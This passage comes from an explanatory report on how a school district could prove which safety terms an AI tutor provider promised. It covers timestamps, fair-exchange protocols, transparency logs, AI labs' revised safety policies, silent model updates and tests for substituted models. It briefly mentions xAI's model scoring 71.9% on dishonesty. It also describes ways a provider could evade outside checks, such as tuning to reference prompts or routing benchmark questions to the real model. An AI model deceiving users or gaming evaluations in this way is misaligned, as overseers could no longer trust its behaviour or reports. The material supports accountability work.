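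Even if B came second, version A required 30 days' written notice before any change, so B could not have taken effect before 31 March. The provider would have to prove that it gave notice. The district's position is strong because of its copy and the notice clause, and would be strong without any timestamp.

It would help somewhat if each version included a version number, the hash of the previous version and a statement that no other version is in force. A provider that signed two such documents for the same day would then have signed a false statement. Someone would still have to see both documents to discover this, so the provider would need to enter every version in a public log.

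### Exchanging signatures and receipts

The district could also insist that both sides sign the same copy, but if the district signs first, the provider can keep the signed copy and never return its own signature. Notices have the opposite problem, because the district could read a notice of the new threshold, dislike it and refuse to sign a receipt.

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, designed an exchange that gives neither the sender nor the receiver an advantage. It needs a third party that both trust, but keeps that party's role small. Applied to the provider's notice, it works as follows:

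1. The provider encrypts the notice with a new key *K* and sends the encrypted text to the district, together with a label for the exchange and a signature.
2. The district cannot read the notice yet. It returns a signed receipt that refers to the label.
3. The provider signs *K* and the label and sends them to the third party.
4. The third party publishes a signed confirmation containing *K*, the label and the names of both sides. Each side downloads it, and the district can now decrypt the notice.

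In a dispute, the district shows the confirmation and the provider's signature from the first step, and the provider shows the same confirmation and the receipt. If the provider stops after the second step, it has a receipt for a text the district could not read, which proves very little without the confirmation.

Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, checked the design with Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. Their model allows an unlimited number of participants, any of whom may abandon the exchange at any point. They proved, for example, that if the district holds the provider's signature from the first step, the provider sent the encrypted notice with that label. The sender's evidence is slightly weaker than the receiver's because it shows only that the district was able to collect the key, not that it did.

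The draft international guidelines that McCullagh and Caelli quote make a similar distinction between proof that someone received a message and proof that they recognised its content. The contract can remove the problem by stating that notice counts from the moment the third party publishes the key.

Zhou and Gollmann (1997), in *Efficient non-repudiation protocol*, reduced the third party's work further, so that it steps in only when one side fails to get the evidence it expects. By 2002, there were enough of these designs for Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou to publish *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols*. Bella and Paulson noted, however, that nobody had yet deployed the protocols. A courier who collects a signature on delivery would be simpler for a single school contract, but an automated exchange makes more sense for a provider that has to notify thousands of customers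 of the same change.

### Keeping evidence valid for years

A student's family might sue long after the tutor has gone out of service. By then the provider's certificate will have expired, and probably the timestamping authority's too. One of the algorithms may also have become weak. In 2001, Adams and colleagues gave SHA-1 and MD5 as examples of hash functions, and researchers have since broken both by constructing different documents with the same hash.

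The remedy is to timestamp the old timestamp while it is still sound. If *σ* is the provider's signature, the district would hold

*T*₁ = token for H(*σ*), issued on 1 March

*T*₂ = token for H(*T*₁), issued later with a newer signature scheme

A court checks these tokens in reverse order. *T*₂ shows that *T*₁ existed at a time when nobody could forge such a token, so *T*₁ is genuine. *T*₁ in turn shows that the provider's signature existed on 1 March. The district can add a *T*₃ when the scheme behind *T*₂ starts to age, but each renewal has to happen before the older scheme fails. Otherwise, the new token could cover a forged one.

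RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, defines a format called an evidence record for chains like this one. An archive can put thousands of documents into one hash tree and renew the timestamp on the root, which takes far less work than renewing a timestamp for each document. The standard has two renewal procedures. If only the signature scheme in the old token is weakening, the archive only needs a new token that covers the old one. If the hash function is weakening, the archive also has to hash the original documents again with a stronger function. Otherwise someone might find a different document that matches the old hash, and the new token would appear to cover it as well.

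The district should also save the certificates and revocation lists from March, since certificate authorities may not keep old ones online indefinitely. Without them, a future court could verify the signature but might not be able to tell whose key made it or whether the key was valid when the terms were signed.

### The December 2026 findings and old signatures

The need for renewal became more concrete in December 2026. On 2 December the NSA, the US government's codebreaking agency, and two other government offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement, which named no algorithms and did not mention signatures. The companies did write that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always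 existed", and that they would not publish exact discovery timelines. Both points matter to anyone relying on an old signature.

Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected from the NSA's guidance, which is mainly for the government's most sensitive networks and their contractors (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noted that the guidance lists most elliptic curves, other than the larger P-384 and P-521, as ones operators should look for, but does not list RSA, an older scheme. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". ECDSA with the P-256 curve and Ed25519, two of the most common signature schemes, use curves of this size.

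*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other accounts. Security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken, although cryptographers use that word even for attacks that may be far from practical. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. These accounts agree about elliptic curves but not about RSA, and none is official. A provider choosing a scheme now should treat P-256 and Ed25519 as unsafe, because little is lost if that turns out to be wrong.

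Suppose the provider signed the March terms with P-256, and an attacker can now calculate its signing key from the public key. The attacker could sign any text and give it any date, and the forged signature would verify just as the genuine one does. The district would then need other evidence that the signature it holds came first. The token of 1 March provides that evidence, as long as nobody could forge the signature before then.

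Nobody outside a small group knows whether that condition holds, because the weaknesses have existed as long as the mathematics has and the companies have withheld the timelines. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Even so, a provider would struggle to use this doubt to dispute terms from March. It would have to suggest that someone with a secret method of breaking internet cryptography used it to forge terms promising a school a stricter content filter. The argument will become more plausible for signatures made after other groups rediscover the methods.

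If the timestamping authority also used P-256, an attacker who could forge the signature could also forge tokens with past dates. A hash printed in a newspaper does not depend on any signature. Bitcoin's record of past blocks depends mainly on SHA-256 hashes, but owners control their bitcoins with signatures on a 256-bit curve. If thieves could forge those signatures, the currency might lose so much value that the people who maintain the chain would stop.

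ML-DSA remains the best choice for signing new terms. The two companies say the new weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics ML-DSA is based on. However, Valsorda wrote that support for ML-DSA certificates is still limited and recommended RSA with 3,072-bit keys, or P-384, as a stopgap.

Valsorda also warned that a system is secure only once it no longer trusts any vulnerable key. If the lawyer's software still accepts certificates signed with P-256, an attacker could forge a certificate in the provider's name for a new ML-DSA key and use that key to sign false terms. The provider could sign the terms with both ML-DSA and RSA and state in them that a valid copy needs both signatures. Anthropic's July attack on HAWK, another post-quantum scheme, is one reason to use both.

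Old signatures are easier to protect than old secrets. An eavesdropper who recorded encrypted messages in March can decrypt them once an attack becomes practical, whatever the sender does now. But the district can still get a new token covering the March terms, signature, certificate and first token, and it should do so before an attack becomes widely available. The new token can come from an authority that uses ML-DSA or from a service that publishes its hashes. The provider would then find it very hard to deny that it promised the 0.80 threshold on 1 March, though the token could not reveal a second version that the provider signed the same morning and never showed anyone.

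## Public logs that keep every version of the terms

A provider that signs two sets of terms on the same morning is relying on nobody seeing both. The district and the journalist can guard against this by looking up the terms in a transparency log, a public list that the provider can add to but not edit. If version B is in the log, the district can read it too. If it is missing, the journalist has good reason to reject it. Anyone can check that the log's operator has not removed or altered old entries, without downloading the whole log each time.

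### Four versions in a Merkle tree

Most transparency logs use the same hash trees as timestamping services. These are usually called Merkle trees, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose a log contains only four versions of the district's terms. V1 is the text of 1 March. V2, from 12 March, changes the address for notices. V3, from 2 April, adds a phone app, and V4, from 20 May, renews the terms from July. All four keep the 0.80 threshold.

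```
                 R4 = H(n12, n34)
                /                \
      n12 = H(h1, h2)      n34 = H(h3, h4)
         /      \             /      \
       h1        h2         h3        h4
       |         |          |         |
       V1        V2         V3        V4
```

Each *h* is the hash of one version, and each node above is the hash of the two nodes below it. The operator signs the root, R4, together with the number of entries and the time. (Real logs also mark single entries and pairs differently before hashing them, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

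To show that V1 is in the log, the district needs an inclusion proof. It has the text, so it can compute h1 itself. The operator supplies h2 and n34, and the district computes

n12 = H(h1, h2)

R4 = H(n12, n34)

If the result matches the signed root, V1 is in the tree. The provider cannot produce such a proof for version B, because it cannot feasibly find hashes that combine with H(B) to give the same root.

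The figure of about 20 hashes for a million documents follows from the height of the tree. A log with *N* entries needs at most log₂ *N* hashes, rounded up:

2¹⁹ = 524,288 < 1,000,000 < 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

With SHA-256, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, less than a short email.

An inclusion proof relates to one root only. The operator could still have rewritten the log since the district last looked, and a consistency proof rules this out. Suppose the district saved the signed root in April, when the log had three entries:

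R3 = H(n12, h3)

In June the district receives R4 and asks how it is related to R3, the root it saved. The operator supplies n12, h3 and h4. The district computes H(n12, h3) and compares it with R3, then computes H(n12, H(h3, h4)) and compares that with R4. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both trees and in the same order. If the operator had replaced V1 with version B in May, n12 would have changed, and no set of hashes would produce both roots. The check requires that the district, or somebody else, kept R3.

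### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already rely on logs like this. After the DigiNotar break-in of 2011, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs to which certificate authorities submit the website certificates they issue. In September 2015 Google found in these logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had created it during internal testing. The log let Google find the certificate within days, though it did not prevent Symantec from creating it. After further problems, browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether.

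Certificate logging works largely because browsers enforce it. Chrome has required proof of logging for new public certificates since 2018, so certificates from an authority that skips the logs cause error messages. Large companies also help by searching the logs for their own names. Safety terms have neither advantage yet. No software refuses to open an AI tutor because its terms are missing from a log, and a school district is unlikely to check a log every week unless somebody sets up an alert.

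### How the SCITT standard would handle the terms

In 2026 the IETF published a standard, RFC 9943, that extends the idea from certificates to signed statements in general. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes the design, known as SCITT (supply chain integrity, transparency and trust). It was intended for software suppliers, who might register a list of components or the result of a security scan, but the log does not need to interpret what it stores, so a provider could register safety terms in the same way.

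In SCITT, the provider is the *issuer*. It creates a *signed statement* by signing the terms together with its own name and a subject name, such as "school-tutor terms". If it uses the same two names for every later version, a reader can find all the versions with one search. The organisation that runs the log is the *transparency service*. It checks the provider's signature and certificate, applies its *registration policy*, adds the statement to the log and returns a *log receipt*.

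The receipt contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature, and the district can check it without going online. The sample proof in the standard is for the last of eight entries and has three hashes, which matches the formula. A service may issue a receipt only once the statement is in the log. Certificate Transparency logs can instead return a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually a day.

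The registration policy is the most useful part for the district. At a minimum, the service must verify the signature and identify the key's owner. It may also require particular fields and compare a new statement with those already in the log. A service for safety terms could require a version number and the hash of the previous version, and refuse a second "version 1" from the same provider on the same subject. The provider could then register version A or version B, but not both. Birkholz and colleagues also require the service to register the policy itself and keep enough information for auditors to repeat its checks, so waiving the rule for a favoured provider would leave evidence.

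Someone other than the issuer can submit a statement. If the service accepts submissions from customers, the district can register the signed March terms in the log itself, even if the provider does not.

Logging the terms does not make them true. According to Birkholz and colleagues, transparency holds dishonest issuers accountable but does not prevent them, and registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement. The order of entries may also differ from the order of signing. The provider could sign version 3 in February and register it in April, so the contract should make the registration date the one that counts.

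Even an append-only log can lose entries. A service whose signing key has been stolen can roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there, which may delete genuine entries along with forged ones. The district should keep its own copies so that it can register them again if necessary. It should also check which signature scheme the service uses. The sample receipt in the standard uses ES256, usually paired with the P-256 curve, but the format allows other schemes. An attacker who broke the service's key could sign a false root but could not make a rewritten log consistent with a root that somebody had saved earlier.

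### When the operator shows two histories

A dishonest operator can deceive people by keeping two logs, without rewriting either. The first entry is version A of the terms in one log and version B in the other. The district sees only the first log and the journalist only the second, and both receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs for months. This is called equivocation, and it's especially easy if the provider runs the log itself.

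The district and the journalist can discover it by comparing roots. If each has a root for a log of four entries and the roots differ, the operator has signed two histories of the same log. Anyone with the operator's public key can verify both signatures, so the two signed roots are enough to prove the misconduct. If the logs have different lengths, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator could not produce. But people have to know of each other to compare roots, and a school lawyer and a journalist who have never met won't exchange them just in case.

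Independent organisations called witnesses make the comparison routine. Each witness keeps a record of the last root it saw. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns the new root only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. The witness doesn't need to read any terms to do this. The district's software then rejects roots with too few countersignatures.

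How many are enough depends on how many witnesses might cheat. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, the software requires *k* countersignatures, and *f* witnesses are dishonest. To maintain two histories, the operator needs 2*k* countersignatures. The honest witnesses each sign one history at most, and the dishonest ones sign both, so the operator can collect no more than (*n* − *f*) + 2*f* = *n* + *f*. It therefore succeeds only if

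*f* ≥ 2*k* − *n*

If three of five witnesses must sign, one dishonest witness is enough to let the log show different versions of the terms to different people. If four must sign, three would have to cheat, but the log would stop working for the district whenever two were offline. If all five belong to one cloud company, in practice they offer no more protection than a single witness.

Registering the terms in several logs is another defence. SCITT allows the provider to register the same statement with more than one service and attach all the receipts. If the district requires receipts from two unrelated services, both would have to equivocate to deceive it. Using several logs carelessly makes matters worse, because the provider could register version A in one and version B in another even if both operators were honest. The contract should name the logs and specify that a version counts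 only if it is in all of them.

### Terms that never reach the log

A provider can also leave its terms out of the log. Birkholz and colleagues note that issuers may refuse to register some or all of their statements. A Merkle tree helps to prove that a document is in the log, but it has no record of documents that nobody submitted. Their remedy is for readers to reject any signed statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust.

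The district can write into its contract that no version of the terms binds either side until both have the receipt. If the provider produced version B in May without a receipt, the district would not need to argue about which document came first. The clause should also cover notices. An auditor who read every entry under "school-tutor terms" up to 20 April would find V1, V2 and V3, all with a threshold of 0.80 and none containing notice of a change to it. The provider would then have difficulty claiming that newer terms allowed 0.95 or that it had given notice, so the remaining dispute would be about what the filter did.

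This protects the district better than it protects the public. Suppose the provider registers its standard terms with the 0.80 threshold, then signs a private amendment with a large customer that wants fewer blocked replies. Both parties are content with the amendment, so neither has a reason to register it. Journalists who read the log would conclude that the provider filters at 0.80 for everyone. If the provider had also registered a public statement such as "we grant no customer a higher threshold," the private deal would at least be a breach of that promise if it ever came out.

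Customers may also have good reasons to keep their contracts private. A provider can then register only a contract's hash, though outsiders can still learn something from the pattern of entries. For example, if a hospital's terms changed three times in the week after an accident, a reader could guess that the accident prompted the changes.

### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic already publishes most of the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes the policy a good test of what a public history adds. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, and the changelog in the current text describes the revisions. Some entries openly describe changes that reduced a protection. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard has to withstand, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. In July 2026,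 it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive fully unredacted risk reports, and required only that at least 200 employees receive them.

The largest change, to Anthropic's commitment to pause, has one of the shortest entries. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, under which the company might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the substance of the commitment, as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

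Version 3.0 dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. The changelog calls that version "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a post for the details. In the post, Anthropic explained the new structure at length but never used the word "pause". As of May 2026, the company's list of versions included marked-up copies for the three later revisions but none for 3.0. This is understandable, since a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed out, but it meant that readers had to compare the old and new texts themselves to find the missing promise.

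Anthropic gave several reasons for changing the promise. Its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the protections at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept the promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would defeat the purpose.

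In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

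The last point is correct and applies to any log. If Anthropic had registered all nine versions with three independent services, version 3.0 would have been just as valid an entry as the others.

Part of the old commitment remains. Under the current text, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if its competitors all have strong protections and it cannot yet match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

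Anthropic's conduct has since diverged from its policy in the other direction, by being stricter than the text. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive's essay announcing the pause, still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for slowing down and expresses the hope of formalising the company's voluntary steps over time. When Anthropic updated its policy page two days later, the July version was still current. The policy's history therefore shows that Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, but not that it had just paused releases. As long as the pause is not in the policy, Anthropic can also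 end it without amending the policy.

### Changelogs, web archives and Watchtower

A changelog contains only what the company chose to list. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a review of the October 2024 version, quotes a promise to update the public text "before any changes take effect". The current version allows publication "prior to or on" the effective date, so a change can now take effect on the day the public first sees it. This difference is small and may have been incidental to the rewrite, but no changelog entry mentions it, so someone who relied on the company's summaries would not know about it.

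In April 2025, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, made a more serious complaint of this kind. He said the company had removed a requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular use) from its Preparedness Framework and had left this out of its list of changes. To settle such a complaint, a reader needs the full text of both versions and the list of changes. A log would supply all three with dates, and no one could suspect OpenAI of editing the older text afterwards.

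Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine can often do the same job. Their large advantage over a log is that they copy public pages without waiting for the company to register anything. But they visit at irregular intervals, so they may miss a version that was online for one afternoon, and site owners can ask to be excluded. Readers also have to trust the archive, since its copies normally come without a consistency proof. This hardly matters for a well-known policy such as Anthropic's, because nobody seriously suspects the archive of forging old copies, but it matters more for a small provider with few visitors. Web archives also won't have the district's contract, because it is private.

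The staff of Watchtower, the Midas Project's dashboard, read the policies, compare them with what companies release, and ask questions, which neither a log nor an archive can do. Two of the cases that Gallagher describes, Google's Deep Think update and xAI's 71.9% dishonesty rate, involved no change to a policy, so a log of policy texts would have contained nothing new.

Gallagher also describes a weakness that a log might conceal. Shortly before a California law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy it, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is less detailed than its scaling policy. Gallagher says the new document defines tiers of risk without attaching binding protections to them, while the scaling policy remains voluntary. Someone who followed only the log entries for the scaling policy would see no change when the new document appeared.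 Readers therefore need to follow everything an issuer registers, and they need someone like the Midas Project to explain how the documents relate.

### Weakening in full view

By the summer of 2026, several companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, as Anthropic had. In July the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a review in which seven experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that the review found Anthropic and OpenAI had made their promises conditional, while Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped theirs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had previously promised to pause whatever their competitors did, according to the same article. The reviewers were also unimpressed by the companies' calls for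 a coordinated pause, since nobody had defined what would trigger it or who would decide.

The published text also helps readers check the review. Sabina Nong, who led the review's evidence gathering, told Krishan that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if its competitors did the same. That overstates the change. One of the two conditions for a delay applies when Anthropic is ahead, regardless of how careful its competitors are, and since April 2026 the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause in other circumstances.

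Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a public radio item from the same week that probably covers the same review, said companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. A log could stop such changes from going unnoticed, but it is doubtful that this would have changed the outcome. Anthropic's rewrite was public from its first day, and newspapers and a video game magazine covered it, but Anthropic did not restore the commitment. Readers' comments had some effect. Five weeks later, Anthropic issued version 3.1, which clarified two passages, including the one on its freedom to pause. It described neither change as significant.

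Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". A company may still hesitate to change its policy if it expects criticism, and it has more reason to hesitate if its customers can leave. But preventing the change requires a law, or a contract that can't be changed without the customer's consent.

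The district's terms require notice of a change but not the district's consent. A provider that wanted a threshold of 0.95 could have registered the change on 11 March and applied it on 10 April without breaching the contract. The district would have had 30 days to object or find another tutor, but no right to keep the filter at 0.80.

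## Whether the model being served is the one the terms describe

By May the district can prove what the provider promised, and the log contains no notice of a change to the filter. But the district can't tell from this what system was answering students between 10 and 20 April. The product is called "school-tutor" in every version of the terms, and the provider can replace nearly every part of it without changing them.

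### What can change behind a name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects how a deployed AI service behaves and that the provider does not publicly disclose. A new filter setting counts even if the model stays the same. The table applies the paper's list of changeable parts to the tutor.

| Part of the service | Possible change | Does the district's record name it? |
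|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training makes the model more willing to discuss self-harm | Yes, as snapshot tutor-0214 |
| Quantisation (storing the weights as less precise numbers) | The provider switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to save memory | No |
| System prompt | The provider deletes the sentence telling the model that its users are children | Yes, by hash |
| Filter | The threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95 | Yes, by version and settings |
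| Routing | A cheaper model answers half the requests in the evening | In part: the terms cover a fallback model but don't name it |
| Retrieval and tools | The tutor starts searching the open web | No |
| Reasoning budget (the computation allowed for each reply) | The provider halves it at busy times | No |

A few more lines would close the gaps. Without those lines, the two sides could argue about whether an 8-bit copy of tutor-0214 still counts as tutor-0214.

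The same model can also behave differently depending on where a customer buys it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own programming interface (API) does not. A school that read about GPT-5's safety on one service and bought it on the other would get different safeguards from the ones it read about.

### Why providers make quick or quiet changes

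Some changes are urgent, which is why the district's terms have an emergency clause. A detailed announcement of a fix could help attackers find the filter's weakness before the fix reaches every server, which may take days. The provider therefore has a good reason to delay the details, but it could still tell the district that the filter had changed and publish a new commitment to its settings.

Saving money is a weaker excuse for keeping a model swap secret. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a provider can cut costs by replacing a large model with a smaller or quantised one while still charging for the original. They add that a provider may send requests to another version because the requested one is overloaded.

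Other changes happen without the provider intending them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran with a system prompt altered by rogue employees or bad updates. In the same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the bugs, which at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model. A notice clause would not have helped during those weeks, because a provider cannot give notice of a bug it has not identified, but outside monitoring might have.

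### The scorecard for silent updates

A customer can request a model by a snapshot identifier such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which refers to one fixed version, or by an alias such as gpt-5, which refers to whichever snapshot the provider currently assigns to it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Software written for the first release would have kept working after the model changed.

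Abraham and Bucknall examined how well outsiders can follow such changes. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions about version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations and similar matters. Some questions were worth up to three points, for a maximum of 37. The mean score was 16.4. OpenAI came first with 23 and Meta last with 8. The details are more informative than the totals:

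| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A published list of the snapshots its aliases refer to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A public way to check that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
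| Terms that allow outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match either to a dated snapshot that customers can request. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a released snapshot. It stated that it had run the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability results were the highest scores from several internal versions.

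Even with an exact model name, a customer could not check which model is running. The API usually returns the model's name with each reply, but the provider fills in that field. The district's tutor is even harder to check because students use it through an app. None of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts (companies that run other developers' models) on four further questions. Six hosts got three points and one got two. Only Together AI published the numerical precision of each model. Replicate labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, which shows that stable labels are practical. But Replicate supplies the label and the customer cannot see what the server loaded, so the label does not let an evaluator verify that the served version is identical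 to the tested one, contrary to what Abraham and Bucknall say.

Customers could try testing the service themselves, but the terms of six of the nine providers may restrict this. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. The other five restrict using the service to build competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. They cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause; press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. A school testing its own tutor is in a very different position from a rival developer, so the figure of six probably overstates the obstacle for the district. A contract that expressly allows tests would still remove the doubt.

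The totals should be read with some caution. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence without rescoring the providers. When Wang and colleagues had two people score companies' safety commitments, the two disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, so OpenAI's one-point lead over Cohere means little. Six of the 29 questions are about the retirement of old models, which matters to software developers but is unrelated to whether a filter is running as promised. The scorecard also uses only public evidence, so a provider may keep perfect internal records of every change and still score zero. The zeros shared by all nine providers are more reliable than the totals, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting them.

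### Which changes a provider should have to disclose

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

- **Capability:** the model's benchmark results or refusals change by more than a set amount, or it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must repeat the full safety evaluation.
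- **Drift:** replies to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a set distance from earlier replies. The provider must update its documentation.
- **Component:** the provider modifies a part such as the system prompt, a filter, retrieval or routing. It must log the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would help the district most. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would activate it immediately, whereas a drift test might miss the change if few of its prompts produced replies scoring between 0.80 and 0.95. But the provider would have to report its own changes, and an employee who forgot the notice clause could also forget the log.

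Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the numerical limits, and they acknowledge that providers could tune their models to the reference prompts while behaviour on other prompts drifts. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving approved testers secret ones. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark services in good faith for research or oversight.

### Google's answer about Deep Think

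The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 depended on what counts as a new model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* at the time required a further risk assessment if a later version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Deep Think uses extra computation on hard problems, and the February update produced the large jump in its reasoning benchmark score described earlier. Google published no safety results with the update, and a spokesperson at first told Gallagher's colleagues that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered Deep Think because it ran on that model.

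A week later, Google's announcement *Gemini 3.1 Pro* contradicted this, describing the new model as "the upgraded core intelligence" that had made the Deep Think results possible. The spokesperson may not have known, or may have been speaking loosely, since the new model is based on Gemini 3 Pro. Either way, people outside Google spent a week discussing the wrong model.

*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who argued that the critics had missed the point. He said a model's ability depends on how much computation people use for each answer, so anyone willing to pay could already get such results from existing models. He concluded that companies should test a model with a large computing budget when they first release it. His recommendation is sensible, but his argument explains little of the jump in Deep Think's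 score from 31.1% to 84.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the same benchmark without Deep Think, so the new model accounts for most of the rise.

Google then corrected its first statement. According to Mowshowitz, Google now said that the framework did not strictly require new tests, but that it had run additional ones and would share the results. It shared them alongside the new model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model stayed below the alert thresholds in four of the five risk areas. In the fifth, cybersecurity, it reached the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level above it.

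These results suggest that the update did not create a serious new danger, and they support Google's claim that it did the testing. However, Google did not include the test dates in the card, so outsiders can't confirm that the tests were run before the 12 February release. Google's argument that no tests were required is hard to accept because the benchmark score had more than doubled.

The argument would be easier to make today. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a large gain in performance now requires another assessment only if Google also believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from GovAI, welcomes the clearer process but notes that it still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

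### Testing for a substituted model

Outsiders can't inspect a provider's servers, so they usually collect replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the promised model, then test whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model. Cai and colleagues tried several versions of this test in 2025.

One approach was to train a classifier to recognise a model's style. In earlier research, such classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models from the same series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues tried the harder task of distinguishing four models from their own quantised copies, using 10,000 training samples for each version. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing.

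Asking the models what they were did not help much either. Their answers usually included the family name and developer, but fewer than 5% of questions about size or precision got a reliable answer. A system prompt claiming that the model was Meta's Llama generally changed even the name in its answer.

Benchmarks were similarly weak at detecting a substituted model, because quantised models often perform almost as well as the originals. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise the benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

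A more general test compares the similarity of replies within each set to their similarity across the two sets. Cai and colleagues counted the positions at which two replies had the same token (a word or part of a word), and combined the counts into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. They then shuffled the two sets together many times to see how large a distance chance alone would produce.

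This worked reasonably well for some larger models if every reply came from the quantised copy. If only 20% did, the test raised the alarm in about 5% of trials, the rate at which it was designed to accuse an honest provider. The definition of the distance explains why mixing is so effective. Let *P* be the distribution of replies from the promised model, *Q* that of the substitute, and *s* the share of requests that go to the substitute. The customer then sees

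*M* = (1 − *s*)*P* + *sQ*

and the squared distance from the promised model is

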